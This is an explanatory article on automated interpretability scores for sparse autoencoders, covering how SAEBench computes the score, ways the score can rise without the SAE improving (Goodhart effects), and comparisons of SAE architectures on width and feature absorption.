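# Automated interpretability scores as benchmark targets for sparse autoencoders

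## What the score measures and how it entered SAE benchmarks

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network trained to rebuild a language model's internal activations from a few active units in a dictionary of thousands or even millions. The units are useful because many respond to something a person can name, such as feminine pronouns or adjectives for a person's expertise. Most individual neurons in a language model do not, because one neuron often fires on several unrelated kinds of text.

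An automated interpretability score measures how well the units of an SAE can be described in words. A language model reads texts on which a unit fires and writes a short description of what they have in common. A language model then uses the description to predict which texts in another set make the unit fire. The share of correct predictions, averaged over a sample of units, is the SAE's score. Since December 2024, the public benchmark suite SAEBench has reported this score alongside measures of reconstruction and sparsity. SAEBench is meant to help researchers choose between SAE designs, which gives them a reason to optimise for the score. Whether raising it would also improve SAEs depends first on what goes into it.

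### What a sparse autoencoder computes

When a language model processes a token (a word or a piece of one), each of its layers produces a vector of numbers, the activation $x$. In Gemma-2-2B, the Google model at the centre of SAEBench, that vector has 2,304 entries. An SAE turns $x$ into a vector $h$, usually much longer, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then turns $h$ back into an approximation of $x$. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, write the basic version as

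$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

The first equation is the encoder. It multiplies the activation by a matrix of learned weights, adds a learned offset and sets every negative result to zero. Each entry of $h$ is one latent, and the number of latents is the SAE's width. The second equation is the decoder. Each latent has its own column in $W_D$, which is a direction in the model's activation space. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's value, then sums the results and adds an offset to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$.

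Training adjusts the weights to minimise a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1$$

The first term grows with the reconstruction error. The second adds up the latents' activations and so pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Researchers want to keep L0, the average number of latents active on a token, low, but a count provides no useful gradient for training, so they penalize the sum instead. An unconstrained network could halve every activation and double every column of $W_D$, which would lower the penalty without changing reconstruction or L0. Training therefore holds the decoder columns at a fixed length. Some later designs do without the penalty. For example, a TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest activations and zeroes the rest, so its designer sets L0 directly.

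Squared error treats all mistakes in $\hat{x}$ alike, although some matter far more than others to the language model. Loss recovered is the usual remedy. Researchers run the model with $\hat{x}$ in place of $x$, measure its next-token prediction loss $H^*$, and compare that with the loss of the untouched model, $H_{\mathrm{orig}}$, and the loss when zeros replace the activation, $H_0$:

$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\mathrm{orig}} - H_0}$$

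Suppose the original model has a loss of 3, zeroing the layer raises it to 11, and replacing the layer's output with the SAE's reconstruction gives 3.4. Loss recovered is then 0.95. A value of 1 means the reconstruction leaves the loss unchanged, and 0 means it is no better than zeroing the layer.

None of these quantities measures whether the latents correspond to concepts that the model uses. Researchers have no list of those concepts to grade a dictionary against, though a few special settings come close. Models that play board games have features with a known correct answer, and researchers have compared SAEs on them, but the tests do not carry over to language models. Makelov and colleagues built a reference dictionary with supervision for one well-studied mechanism in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, but this required detailed prior knowledge of that one task. Everywhere else, designers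 optimise reconstruction at a given sparsity and hope that meaningful latents follow, as they often do. Karvonen and colleagues give an extreme counterexample. An SAE of infinite width and an L0 of 1 could in theory reconstruct every activation perfectly, in effect by keeping a separate latent for each one, but its dictionary would explain nothing.

### From neurons to latents to a benchmark

Automated scoring began as a way to grade descriptions of neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills and colleagues (2023) prompted GPT-4 with texts on which a GPT-2 neuron was active and asked for a short description of the neuron. They then had GPT-4 use only that description to "simulate" the neuron by predicting its activation on each token of a text. The description's score was the correlation between the predicted and true activations. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues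 at Anthropic used a similar approach on the latents of SAEs trained on Claude 3 Sonnet.

An SAE can have millions of latents, which makes simulation expensive. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) estimated that token-by-token simulation with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model would cost about 18,700 dollars per 100,000 latents. They also objected that researchers usually ran simulation only on texts where the latent was active, which are less than 0.01% of the relevant texts. On its blog, EleutherAI, the research group behind the work, illustrated what this misses with a latent that fires on the word "stop" only in some contexts. A simulator given an over-broad description could mark every "stop" and still reach a high correlation.

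So Paulo and colleagues changed what a description has to do. In their version it serves as a yes-or-no classifier, which must separate texts that activate the latent from texts that do not. Two of their tests became standard:

- Detection: the judge, a language model, reads the description and a whole text, and answers whether the text activates the latent. It need not say where.
- Fuzzing: the judge sees a text with certain tokens marked, and answers whether the marks are on the tokens where the latent fires.

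The two tests catch different faults. A description that names the right tokens but ignores their context can score well on fuzzing but does worse on detection, especially when the tokens are common words. Both tests are cheap, at $588 per 100,000 latents for detection and $676 for fuzzing with the same Llama model.

Paulo and colleagues also compared the scores with the judgments of people, who rated how well a description fitted a text on a four-point scale. The comparison covered 81 descriptions and 700 texts. The Spearman correlation with the human ratings (a comparison of rankings that runs from -1 to 1) was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. This is moderate agreement on a modest sample, and the raters did not judge whether the latents were useful.

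Until then, the score had been used to grade descriptions. Paulo and colleagues briefly proposed using it to grade SAEs too, writing that the aggregate score of an SAE's descriptions can reveal if the SAE is of poor quality overall. This is a large step, because a low score can come from a latent without any simple meaning, but also from a weak explainer (the model that writes the descriptions) or a weak judge. In the team's own tests, smaller judges gave lower scores. Two of the same researchers, Paulo and Belrose (2026), later made this objection explicit in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*. They argue that scoring through descriptions makes it hard to separate the quality of the description process from the interpretability of the latent, and they find only weak consensus on which benchmarks to use. A comparison between two SAEs is still valid if both are scored with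 the same explainer and judge, and if the weaknesses of those models do not favour one of the designs.

The score gained its current role in SAE benchmarking through SAEBench. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) announced a beta version on 10 December 2024, released version 1.0 in March 2025 and published the paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) that year. They objected that most work on new SAE designs showed only better reconstruction at a given sparsity. They wanted standard tests closer to what practitioners care about, and they trained over 200 SAEs of seven architectures for others to compare against. They included automated interpretability, which was already widely used, although they noted that it had often failed to distinguish between architectures.

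### How SAEBench computes the score

The procedure follows detection closely. For each SAE it has four steps.

1. The software runs the language model over 2 million tokens of text, in sequences of 128 tokens, and records where each latent fires. It takes a sample of 1,000 latents and leaves out dead ones, which never fire.
2. For each latent in the sample it collects the sequences with the strongest activations, and draws some more with a probability proportional to activation strength. It highlights the tokens on which the latent fires. OpenAI's small model gpt-4o-mini reads these sequences and writes a description.
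3. The software puts together a test set of 14 sequences without highlights: ten random ones, two with top activations and two drawn by activation strength. It then shuffles them.
4. A judge, again gpt-4o-mini, receives the description and the 14 sequences and predicts which of them activate the latent. The score is the accuracy of these predictions.

With 14 texts, a single latent's score can only change in steps of about 0.07, though averaging over many latents gives a finer number. If none of the ten random texts activates the latent, a judge that answers "no" to every text gets ten out of fourteen right, or 0.71, without using the description. Other implementations give such a judge a lower score. Neuronpedia, a public website where researchers browse SAE latents, documents a fuzzing score called *eleuther_fuzz* that averages the judge's accuracy on activating cases and its accuracy on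 non-activating cases. A judge that always answers "no" gets 0.5 on that scale. In SAEBench, a score of 0.75 is therefore only slightly better than always answering "no", while on Neuronpedia it is much better.

The four activating texts also lean towards strong activations. In their own experiments, Paulo and colleagues used 100 activating texts per latent, ten from each tenth of the activation range, and 100 non-activating ones. They found that descriptions based on top examples alone were concise and specific but failed on weaker activations, and pointed out that a test made up of the strongest examples would have hidden this.

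Karvonen and colleagues do not state whether a "yes" from the judge counts as right or wrong when a random text happens to activate the latent. The README of the public repository, SAE Bench's *A framework for evaluating sparse autoencoders*, does not address this either; it covers installation, settings and running times. The paper describes the judge as predicting which sequences "would activate" the latent, which suggests that its answers are marked against the true activation. If they were marked by which pool the text came from, a judge with a perfect description would lose points on every latent that fires often.

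It is not rare for a random sequence to activate the latent. In an SAE with 65,000 latents and an L0 of 100, the average latent fires on about 0.15% of tokens. If those firings were independent, about 18% of random 128-token sequences would contain at least one. Real latents fire in clumps and at very unequal rates, so the true figure should be lower, but at a fixed L0 it rises steeply as the SAE gets narrower. EleutherAI's description of detection rules this case out by defining random texts as those on which the latent does not fire.

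The score does not reflect some properties of an SAE. Dead latents do not lower it, so an SAE with half its dictionary unused can score as well as one with no dead latents. At a width of 65,000, the sampled latents make up about 1.5% of the dictionary. The score depends on when latents fire, which the encoder determines, and not on the decoder directions, which a researcher would use to change the model's behaviour.

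### The score among eight metrics

SAEBench reports the automated score as one of eight metrics:

- L0 and loss recovered: how few latents fire on a token, and how much of the model's next-token performance survives when the reconstruction replaces the activation.
- Automated interpretability: how accurately a judge predicts activating texts from a latent's description.
- Sparse probing: how well a simple classifier recognises a known concept, such as a profession or a programming language, from one latent or a handful.
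- Feature absorption: how far a general latent ("starts with S") stays silent on some of its cases because more specific latents have taken them over.
- Unlearning: how much accuracy on dangerous-biology questions drops when researchers force the relevant latents to negative values, with accuracy on other subjects nearly intact.
- Spurious correlation removal: how well deleting a few latents rids a classifier of an unwanted cue, such as gender in a classifier for professions.
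- Targeted probe perturbation: whether deleting the latents for one class harms the classifier for that class and spares the others.
- RAVEL: whether an edit to the latents can change one fact about an entity, such as the country Paris is in, and leave another, such as the language people speak there.

The repository has since added a second version of sparse probing.

Karvonen and colleagues decline to combine the eight metrics into a single number. They argue that users who need faithful reconstruction would weight the metrics differently from users who need readable latents, and that any weighting would be arbitrary because the metrics differ in scale and noise. A single number would also hide trade-offs. In their data, a low L0 tends to help the automated score but hurt reconstruction, and no configuration was best on every metric.

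The refusal is sensible, but it gives the automated score an outsized role. The suite sorts its metrics under four headings (concept detection, interpretability, reconstruction and feature disentanglement), and this score is the only one under "interpretability", so a reader who asks which SAE is the most interpretable will find only one column with that name. The score also works on any latent that fires, whereas probing, absorption and the disentanglement tests need labelled concepts and so reach only a small fraction of an SAE's latents, as Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge. It takes about nine minutes per SAE on a single consumer graphics card and needs no preparation, while RAVEL takes 45 minutes plus another 45 for setup. Karvonen and colleagues warn, however, that the score may not capture what a researcher learns from studying latents by hand.

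### Reporting, selecting and training

People can treat the score as a target in three ways, and the pressure on it differs a great deal between them.

The mildest use of the score is to report it. *Group-SAE* (2024) proposes saving computation by training SAEs for groups of layers instead of for every layer. It reports detection and fuzzing scores for these SAEs and for ordinary ones to show how the change affects interpretability. The scores come from 64 random latents per SAE, with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash as both explainer and judge. The design came first, and the score served as a check. There is still some pressure to score well, because a design that scores badly is harder to publish.

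Researchers go further when they use the score for selection, training many SAEs and keeping the one that scores best. SAEBench lists choosing the best SAE for a task and tuning training settings among its intended uses. Its baseline suite alone combines seven architectures, three widths and six levels of sparsity, which makes 126 candidates for each language model. With more candidates, the winner is more likely to have scored best for some reason other than quality, such as luck in which latents were sampled or a trait that raises the judge's scores. Automation can greatly increase the number of candidates. *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*, a LessWrong post, describes having an AI agent search for better designs. That search apparently used a synthetic benchmark rather than the automated interpretability score, and the discussion includes a warning not to assume that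 such gains carry over to SAEs for real language models. But the same process could run on any score that a program can compute, including the automated interpretability score.

None of the seven architectures in SAEBench includes the score in its training objective. Their losses contain reconstruction and, in some form, sparsity, and the score is computed only after training. The obstacles to training on it are practical. The score depends on a written description and a judge's yes-or-no answers, so ordinary gradient training cannot propagate it back to the SAE's weights. Computing it is also slow. SAEBench's SAEs train on 500 million tokens in batches of 2,048, which is about 244,000 steps, and a nine-minute evaluation at every step would take more than four years. Anyone who wanted to train on the score would have to evaluate rarely and on few latents, or replace the judge with a faster,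 differentiable approximation, which would be another proxy.

Training the explainer is easier. Paulo and colleagues suggest using their scores as a feedback signal for training explainer models and tuning the pipeline around them. This is reasonable for someone who wants good descriptions of a given SAE, but in a benchmark it means that an SAE's score can rise from one version of the pipeline to the next without any change to its weights.

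## How optimising for the score could raise it without improving the SAE

A better explainer tends to raise all SAEs' scores together, so it distorts comparisons between them only to a limited extent. Changes to the SAEs themselves are a bigger worry, because several should raise the score without making the latents more useful. Most of these result from how SAEBench computes the score. The calculations below are arithmetic on SAEBench's published settings, not measurements, and use invented examples where stated.

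### How far real scores are above the floor

Real SAEs score above the floor of 0.714 (ten out of 14) that a judge reaches by always answering "no", but by less than the raw numbers suggest. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the test five times on a 65,000-latent SAE from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma models. The average score was 0.839. Measured from the floor, that is

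$$\frac{0.839 - 0.714}{1 - 0.714} \approx 0.44$$

or 44% of the distance between ignoring the description and getting every answer right.

An SAEBench score of 0.839 means that the judge classified about 11.7 of 14 texts correctly, 1.7 more than it would by always answering "no". Very different judges could get this score. If the descriptions are too narrow, a judge might reject all ten random texts but recognise fewer than two of the four activating ones. If the descriptions are too broad, a judge might recognise all four activating texts but wrongly answer "yes" to more than two of the random ones. Neuronpedia's scale, which averages accuracy on activating and non-activating cases, would give the first judge 0.72 and the second 0.89.

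### Rarer latents make an easier test

The floor is 0.714 only if the random texts do not activate the latent. How often this happens depends on the SAE's width and L0, so a designer can raise the score by changing these without improving any description.

Assume that all $W$ latents fire equally often and that firings on different tokens are independent. A latent then fires on a given token with probability $L_0/W$, and somewhere in a 128-token text with probability

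$$p = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{L_0}{W}\right)^{128}$$

At an L0 of 80, $p$ is 0.47 for an SAE with 16,384 latents and 0.14 for one with 65,536. Now take a judge whose description covers only strong activations. It says "yes" to the four selected texts and to a share $q$ of the random texts on which the latent fires. If the software marks answers against the latent's true activation, the expected score is

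$$1 - \frac{10}{14}\,(1-q)\,p$$

With $q = 0$, the judge misses every weak activation in both SAEs but still scores 0.67 on the narrow one and 0.90 on the wide one. With $q = 0.5$, the scores are 0.83 and 0.95. L0 and width enter the formula only as a ratio, so cutting the narrow SAE's L0 from 80 to 20 raises the score as much as making that SAE four times wider.

This effect depends on how the software labels a random text that activates the latent, which Karvonen and colleagues do not specify. If the software counts every random text as inactive, the judge with $q = 0$ gets a perfect score at both widths. A judge that predicts every firing correctly then loses points for doing so and gets the scores of 0.67 and 0.90, and the wide SAE still has the advantage. If the software discards random texts that activate the latent, the effect disappears.

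Because real firings are clumped and uneven, the average $p$ is lower than this and the gap is probably narrower. Karvonen and colleagues find that scores generally rise with width and often with lower L0, which fits the predicted direction. But a wider dictionary may also contain latents that really are more specific and easier to describe. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing latents that fire equally often in both SAEs.

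Rarity also hides descriptions that are too broad. If a latent fires on one text in 1,000 and its description fits that text and 19 others, a judge following the description will be wrong 19 out of 20 times when it says "yes" to a random text. But it will make only 0.19 such errors on average across ten random texts, so the expected score is 0.986. A more common latent, firing on one text in 100, would get 0.864 with a description that is too broad by the same factor. Neuronpedia's way of averaging does not help much, because the random texts still include almost none that fit the description without activating the latent. A stricter test would use texts that resemble the activating ones but do not activate the latent.

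### What the score leaves out

Researchers usually want more from an SAE than latents that are easy to describe, and a design could raise its score by neglecting any quality that the score doesn't measure.

The clearest case is the decoder, which the automated score does not measure. If someone trains an SAE and then shuffles its decoder directions among the latents, the encoder is unchanged, so every latent fires on the same tokens and the score stays the same apart from sampling noise. But the shuffle ruins the reconstruction, and adding the direction of a "chess" latent to the model's activations will push the model towards something unrelated. Chanin built such an SAE as a deliberately broken control for other metrics. The automated score could not be included in that test because the activations were artificial and had no text behind them.

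A designer could sacrifice reconstruction less obviously than by shuffling the decoder, for example by raising each latent's firing threshold after training so that the latent fires only on its strongest examples. This removes the weak activations, where Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions based on top examples fail. It also lowers L0. The score should rise, but the SAE would lose whatever information the weak activations carried.

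A latent can also fire exactly where its description predicts without influencing what the language model does. In an extreme case, an SAE could have one latent for each token in the model's vocabulary, with L0 equal to 1. The descriptions would be trivial ("the word 'table'") and the score close to perfect, but a researcher would learn only which words are in the text. A less extreme SAE could raise its score by devoting more of its dictionary to single words and less to abstract concepts. The score may not expose such problems, since *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that, in many settings, SAEs trained on randomly initialised networks get similar scores to SAEs trained on trained networks.

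Because the score is averaged over latents, there are two more ways to raise it without improving the SAE. For example, if half the latents in a hypothetical dictionary score 0.94 and half score 0.74, the average is 0.84.

- Dead latents: a training method that lets half of the hard-to-describe latents die raises the average to 0.87, because the score leaves dead latents out. The SAE now represents less than it did.
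- Duplicates: a method that replaces each easy latent with three equally easy ones raises the average to 0.89, with no new concept in the dictionary. Exact copies would fire together and increase L0. Splitting a concept into narrower cases avoids this cost, because only one of the fragments needs to fire at a time.

Dead latents have already misled SAEBench's users once, when comparing feature absorption. In December 2024 Karvonen and colleagues wrote that the field had optimised reconstruction at a given sparsity and had adopted designs with much worse absorption than the older ReLU SAEs. This looked like a Goodhart effect. In March 2025 they reported that, after better training, the ReLU SAEs had the most absorption of all. They believed that the earlier versions had scored well because many of their latents were dead. The reversal is also a reason not to diagnose a Goodhart effect from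 one comparison.

Finally, the score evaluates only the latents an SAE has, so missing concepts don't lower it. An SAE with a single live latent that fires on one rare word could get a nearly perfect score. Absorption creates smaller gaps of the same kind. For example, a "mammal" latent may not fire on pigs because a "pig" latent fires instead. A judge given the description "mammals" will then make a mistake only if the ten random texts include one that is about pigs and no other mammal. The four activating texts cannot reveal the gap, because the software picks them from places where the latent fires.

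### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

These routes do not all need the same kind of optimisation pressure. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four kinds of Goodhart effect, which they define as optimisation causing the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse.

The simplest model of **regressional** Goodhart treats the proxy $M$ as the goal $G$ plus random noise. Choosing the candidate with the highest $M$ favours both high $G$ and high noise, so the winner's score overstates its quality on average. This happens with any imperfect proxy. Selection still helps in this model, because candidates with a high $M$ have a higher $G$ on average than the rest. If $G$ and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, about half of the winner's lead over the average score reflects higher $G$.

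Luck seems to be a small part of the problem for the automated score. The scores from Chanin's five runs had a standard deviation of 0.004. If all 126 SAEs in SAEBench's baseline suite for one language model were equally good and had the same noise, the luckiest would score about 2.6 standard deviations too high, or roughly 0.01. The larger errors are systematic. An SAE that scores higher because of rare or single-word latents will do so on every run, so averaging over more runs does not help. If such a trait also lowers quality, as raised thresholds do, selecting for the score can favour worse SAEs.

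Nobody can yet tell how much of the variation in automated interpretability scores reflects differences in SAE quality. Chanin checked some other metrics against the truth using a synthetic model whose 16,384 underlying features are known. The same check isn't possible for the automated interpretability score because it needs natural-language text.

**Extremal.** A proxy can track the goal well over the usual range and fail outside it. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. The evidence for the automated score comes from SAEs trained for reconstruction and sparsity. Karvonen and colleagues observed that scores rise on average during training, and Paulo and colleagues found moderate agreement with human raters. A search over thousands of designs might select one that resembles the word-by-word dictionary, and these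 findings give little assurance that the score would be reliable for such a design.

In the **causal** variant, an intervention breaks the link between proxy and goal. The most direct version, which Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation, is like a teacher changing grades without the students learning any more. Deleting latents because they score badly is close to this. Another version intervenes on a shared cause of the proxy and the goal. For example, lowering L0 may, up to a point, make latents both more meaningful and easier to describe. Once a designer has forced L0 as low as it will go, it no longer varies between candidates, so any remaining link between score and quality must come from something else.

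**Adversarial** effects require a second party with different aims. The people who run a benchmark want better SAEs, while an author submitting a new design also wants that design to win. The author can exploit any of the other three effects, knowingly or not. Automated search could add to this pressure. One commenter on Karvonen and colleagues' LessWrong announcement proposed studying automated scientists that use the suite's evaluations as proxy metrics.

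A researcher who only chooses among finished SAEs therefore faces the regressional and extremal effects. The causal effect arises when someone changes an SAE to raise its score, whether by training on the score or by adjusting thresholds by hand and keeping the settings that score higher. Adversarial effects can accompany both choosing and changing SAEs, depending on who stands to gain.

### A benchmark tuned to match the score

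The automated score has already been used as an optimisation target, though for designing another benchmark rather than an SAE. Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025) designed *CE-Bench* to measure interpretability without a language-model judge, which would make the measurement cheaper and easier to reproduce.

They had GPT-4.1 write pairs of contrasting stories about 1,000 subjects, five pairs for each. For every pair, their method averages each latent's activation over the tokens of each story, giving two vectors $V_1$ and $V_2$, and computes two quantities:

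- The contrastive score $C$ is the largest entry of $|V_1 - V_2|$ after rescaling. It is high when at least one latent responds very differently to the two stories.
- The independence score $I$ is the largest entry, again after rescaling, of the difference between $V_1 + V_2$ and its average over all 5,000 pairs. It is high when at least one latent responds unusually to this subject.

The plain benchmark score, $C + I$, had a Spearman correlation of 0.55 with the published SAEBench interpretability scores of 48 SAEs. Gulko and colleagues then subtracted a sparsity term $S$, which evidently grows as more of the dictionary fires, and searched for the weight that gave the best agreement with existing results. The correlation was 0.68 with a weight of 1 and 0.71 with a weight of 0.25, which they adopted. The two benchmarks put 70% of SAE pairs in the same order without the penalty and 77% with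 the chosen weight, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

They seem to have chosen the weight on the same 48 SAEs, since the other 45 in their study have no public SAEBench scores to compare with. This is a minor flaw, because tuning a single weight leaves little room for overfitting. The bigger problem is what the penalty measures. $S$ contains no information about what any latent means, yet adding it moved the rankings noticeably closer to SAEBench's, probably because SAEBench's score also tends to favour sparser SAEs. That preference may be partly deserved and partly a result of the easier test given to latents that rarely fire. Either way, CE-Bench now includes it, so an SAE can move up by firing less even if its response to the stories does not improve.

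Gulko and colleagues describe the SAEBench scores as ground truth, but those scores are also proxies, and agreement between two proxies is weak evidence for either when somebody has tuned one to match the other. The comparison of architectures also left out Matryoshka SAEs, which learn concepts at several levels of generality, because the SAEBench scores it needed were missing. Matryoshka SAEs would have been a good test of whether the two benchmarks agree when the usual proxies are misleading, because they do best on several of SAEBench's other metrics but score slightly worse on reconstruction at a given sparsity.

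*When Internal Feedback Goodharts* also tested optimising latents directly, in a small experiment with a robot controller where the reward was based on the latents' activations, not the quality of their descriptions. Picking actions for a high SAE reward raised the reward well above that of random picks, but the robot succeeded in only one of four episodes, the same as with random picks, while the unmodified controller succeeded in all four. Neither this experiment nor CE-Bench shows what would happen to an SAE trained on the automated interpretability score.

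### Whether reporting many metrics solves the problem

The best reply to these worries is that SAEBench's metrics are meant to be read together. Karvonen and colleagues argue that, without a single ideal measure, the best option is a detailed picture from diverse ones. Most of the tricks above would show up in another of the suite's metrics. The table gives the expected effects, inferred from the definitions.

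| Change to the SAE | Automated score | Where else it should show |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled decoder directions | No change | Loss recovered and RAVEL collapse |
| Higher firing thresholds | Rises | Loss recovered falls |
| One latent per vocabulary token | Rises | Loss recovered falls, and so does sparse probing for concepts such as sentiment |
| Hard-to-describe latents left to die | Rises | Firing statistics reveal the dead latents |
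| Easy concepts split into many latents | Rises | Spurious correlation removal may worsen, and some latents may point in similar directions |

Karvonen and colleagues also advise testing a new method at several levels of sparsity, with an L0 between 20 and 200, against directly comparable baselines. This guards against mistaking a lower L0 for a better design. If the baselines also have the same width, the new SAE can't score higher simply because it is wider.

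Even at equal L0 and width, an SAE's score can rise without the SAE improving. L0 counts the firings of all latents, but the automated score is computed on a sample of them, so an SAE can concentrate its firings in a few latents that the sample will mostly miss. Suppose that 40 latents fire on every token in the SAE with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 80. The others then share the remaining 40 firings per token and fire about half as often as before. Under the same assumptions as in the width example, with $q = 0$, the expected score of one of these other latents rises from 0.67 to 0.81. A sample of 1,000 latents would contain only two or three of the 40 that always fire. SAEBench's core statistics include the percentage of latents that fire very often, so a careful reader could notice the problem, but someone who looks only at the headline metrics would miss it.

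The other metrics also have to be reliable enough to act as a check. Chanin advises against using two of them, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, to evaluate SAEs. Chanin also found that the metrics' rankings of four similar variants of one architecture were almost unrelated to one another, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.08.

When metrics agree so little, a long list of them can make it easier to claim an improvement. If eight metrics ranked four variants independently and at random, any given variant would have a 90% chance of coming first on at least one. An author who picks the headline metric after seeing the results could then present almost any variant as an improvement. Naming that metric in advance, and reporting the others regardless of their results, would prevent most of this.

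## What comparisons of SAE architectures show

Several teams have trained different SAE designs under matched conditions and compared them on interpretability and other measures. The designers mostly wanted better reconstruction or less absorption, not a high automated score, so their comparisons cannot show what happens when someone optimises for the score. They do show which qualities rise and fall with the score under ordinary training, and therefore which ones selecting for it would tend to improve or worsen.

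### The first comparisons, in 2024

*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024), one of the early comparisons, used human judges. It introduced the Gated SAE to remove a side effect of the sparsity penalty. The penalty grows with the size of every activation, so a standard ReLU SAE learns to underestimate how strongly its latents fire. A Gated SAE calculates separately whether a latent fires and how strongly, and the penalty applies only to the first calculation. At many of the sites tested, Gated SAEs recovered the same loss with half the L0.

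Rajamanoharan and colleagues asked raters to judge the interpretability of 342 latents from SAEs on two models, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. Half came from Gated SAEs and half from standard ones, and the raters did not know which. The raters wrote an explanation where they could find one and marked each latent as interpretable, maybe interpretable or not interpretable. With these answers scored as 2, 1 and 0, the Gated latents averaged 0.13 higher, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26 (p = 0.06). The researchers concluded that Gated latents were at least comparable to standard ones, but could not say they were better.

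Karvonen and colleagues cite this study as a case of automated interpretability failing to distinguish between architectures, but the ratings came from people. If people cannot reliably tell two designs apart either, similar automated scores may reflect a real similarity. But the raters may have shared a weakness with the automated test. They looked mainly for an explanation of each latent's strongest activations, so a latent that behaved oddly elsewhere could still be rated well.

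Anthropic's interpretability team also compared SAE designs that year. On its Transformer Circuits Thread, the team confirmed that Gated and TopK SAEs reconstruct better than standard ones at a given L0, and said it wanted to check that their latents were no harder to interpret. Lindsey, Cunningham and Conerly reported on interpretability evaluations in the August 2024 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. According to Karvonen and colleagues, most variants performed about equally well, and better than the standard ReLU SAE. Anthropic asked readers to treat everything in that edition as preliminary, like results a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

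### Seven designs under the same conditions

SAEBench made this kind of comparison much larger. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M, a much smaller model. Besides ReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs, they included four other designs:

- JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold and sets activations below it to zero.
- BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more latents than others.
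- P-annealing changes the form of the sparsity penalty during training.
- Matryoshka BatchTopK must also reconstruct the activation from smaller parts of its dictionary.

Each design was trained at widths of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, with six target L0 values from 20 to 640. Designs that rely on a penalty cannot hit a target exactly, and the trained SAEs' L0 ranged from about 20 to 1,000. All the SAEs were trained on the same data in the same order.

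The ranking of SAE architectures depends heavily on the metric. At an L0 below 100, BatchTopK has the best loss recovered, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-annealing and ReLU. Between 100 and 500, most of these gaps nearly close, though P-annealing and ReLU stay behind. On absorption, P-annealing beats Gated, and Matryoshka beats all the others. Matryoshka SAEs also lead on spurious correlation removal, targeted probe perturbation and RAVEL at an L0 between 40 and 200, but they often lose their advantage above 200.

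The automated score separates the designs much less. Karvonen and colleagues found it hard to tell TopK, BatchTopK, P-annealing, Gated and JumpReLU apart on SAEBench's metrics in general. In a separate test against cruder alternatives, Gemma Scope SAEs scored well above individual neurons and above principal components (the directions along which activations vary most). So the score can detect large differences in readability, but researchers choosing between modern SAE designs are usually looking for smaller ones.

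### How width raises the score and worsens absorption

Changing an SAE's width has clearer effects. As width grows from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, the automated score and loss recovered generally rise for every architecture. Absorption worsens for all, though only slightly for Matryoshka. Spurious correlation removal worsens for most architectures but generally improves for Matryoshka. It also improves for ReLU in one of the more detailed analyses, although ReLU starts from the lowest scores.

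The pattern continues up to a million latents in Gemma Scope's SAEs, which Karvonen and colleagues evaluated at three layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Wider SAEs consistently had better automated interpretability scores and loss recovered, but they did worse on absorption, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation.

The reason is probably how a sparse dictionary uses extra latents. In **feature splitting**, several narrow latents replace one general latent. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found an SAE with one latent for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens starting with an uppercase "L". They do not consider this a problem in itself, because a researcher can find both latents and may even prefer the finer distinction. More is lost when the language model uses a general concept of punctuation but the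 SAE has only separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks, and none for punctuation as a whole.

**Feature absorption** is harder to notice. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" and "short" as two perpendicular directions of length 1, $s$ and $w$. On the token "short" its activation is $s + w$. An SAE could represent this with two latents, each firing at strength 1. It could also point the "short" latent along $s + w$ and keep the "starts with S" latent silent on that token. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the second uses one active latent instead of two. It also lowers the sparsity penalty from 2 to about 1.41, because a single latent whose direction has length 1 must fire at $\sqrt{2}$ to reconstruct $s + w$. TopK SAEs have no such penalty, but absorption still helps them because it frees a place for another latent that can improve the reconstruction.

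Chanin and colleagues reproduced this in a toy model with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then made one feature, present in 5% of cases, occur only alongside another, present in 25%. The latent for the more common feature stopped firing whenever the rarer feature was present. Together, the two latents fired an average of 0.25 times per input, instead of the 0.30 expected if each fired whenever its feature was present.

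The same thing happens in real language models. In one Gemma Scope SAE, a latent appeared to detect tokens starting with S but did not fire on "short". A latent for the word "short" fired instead, and its decoder direction contained part of the "starts with S" direction. When Chanin and colleagues set the "short" latent to zero, it damaged the model's ability to name the first letter far more than removing any other latent did. The damage largely disappeared if they removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction before zeroing it. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser SAEs.

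SAEBench turns this into a score with a classifier trained to recognise first letters from the model's activations. The classifier gives a direction for each letter. If $M$ is the amount that the main latents for a letter contribute along that direction on a given token, and $A$ is the amount from other latents that make up for them, the absorption score for the token is

$$\frac{A}{A + M}$$

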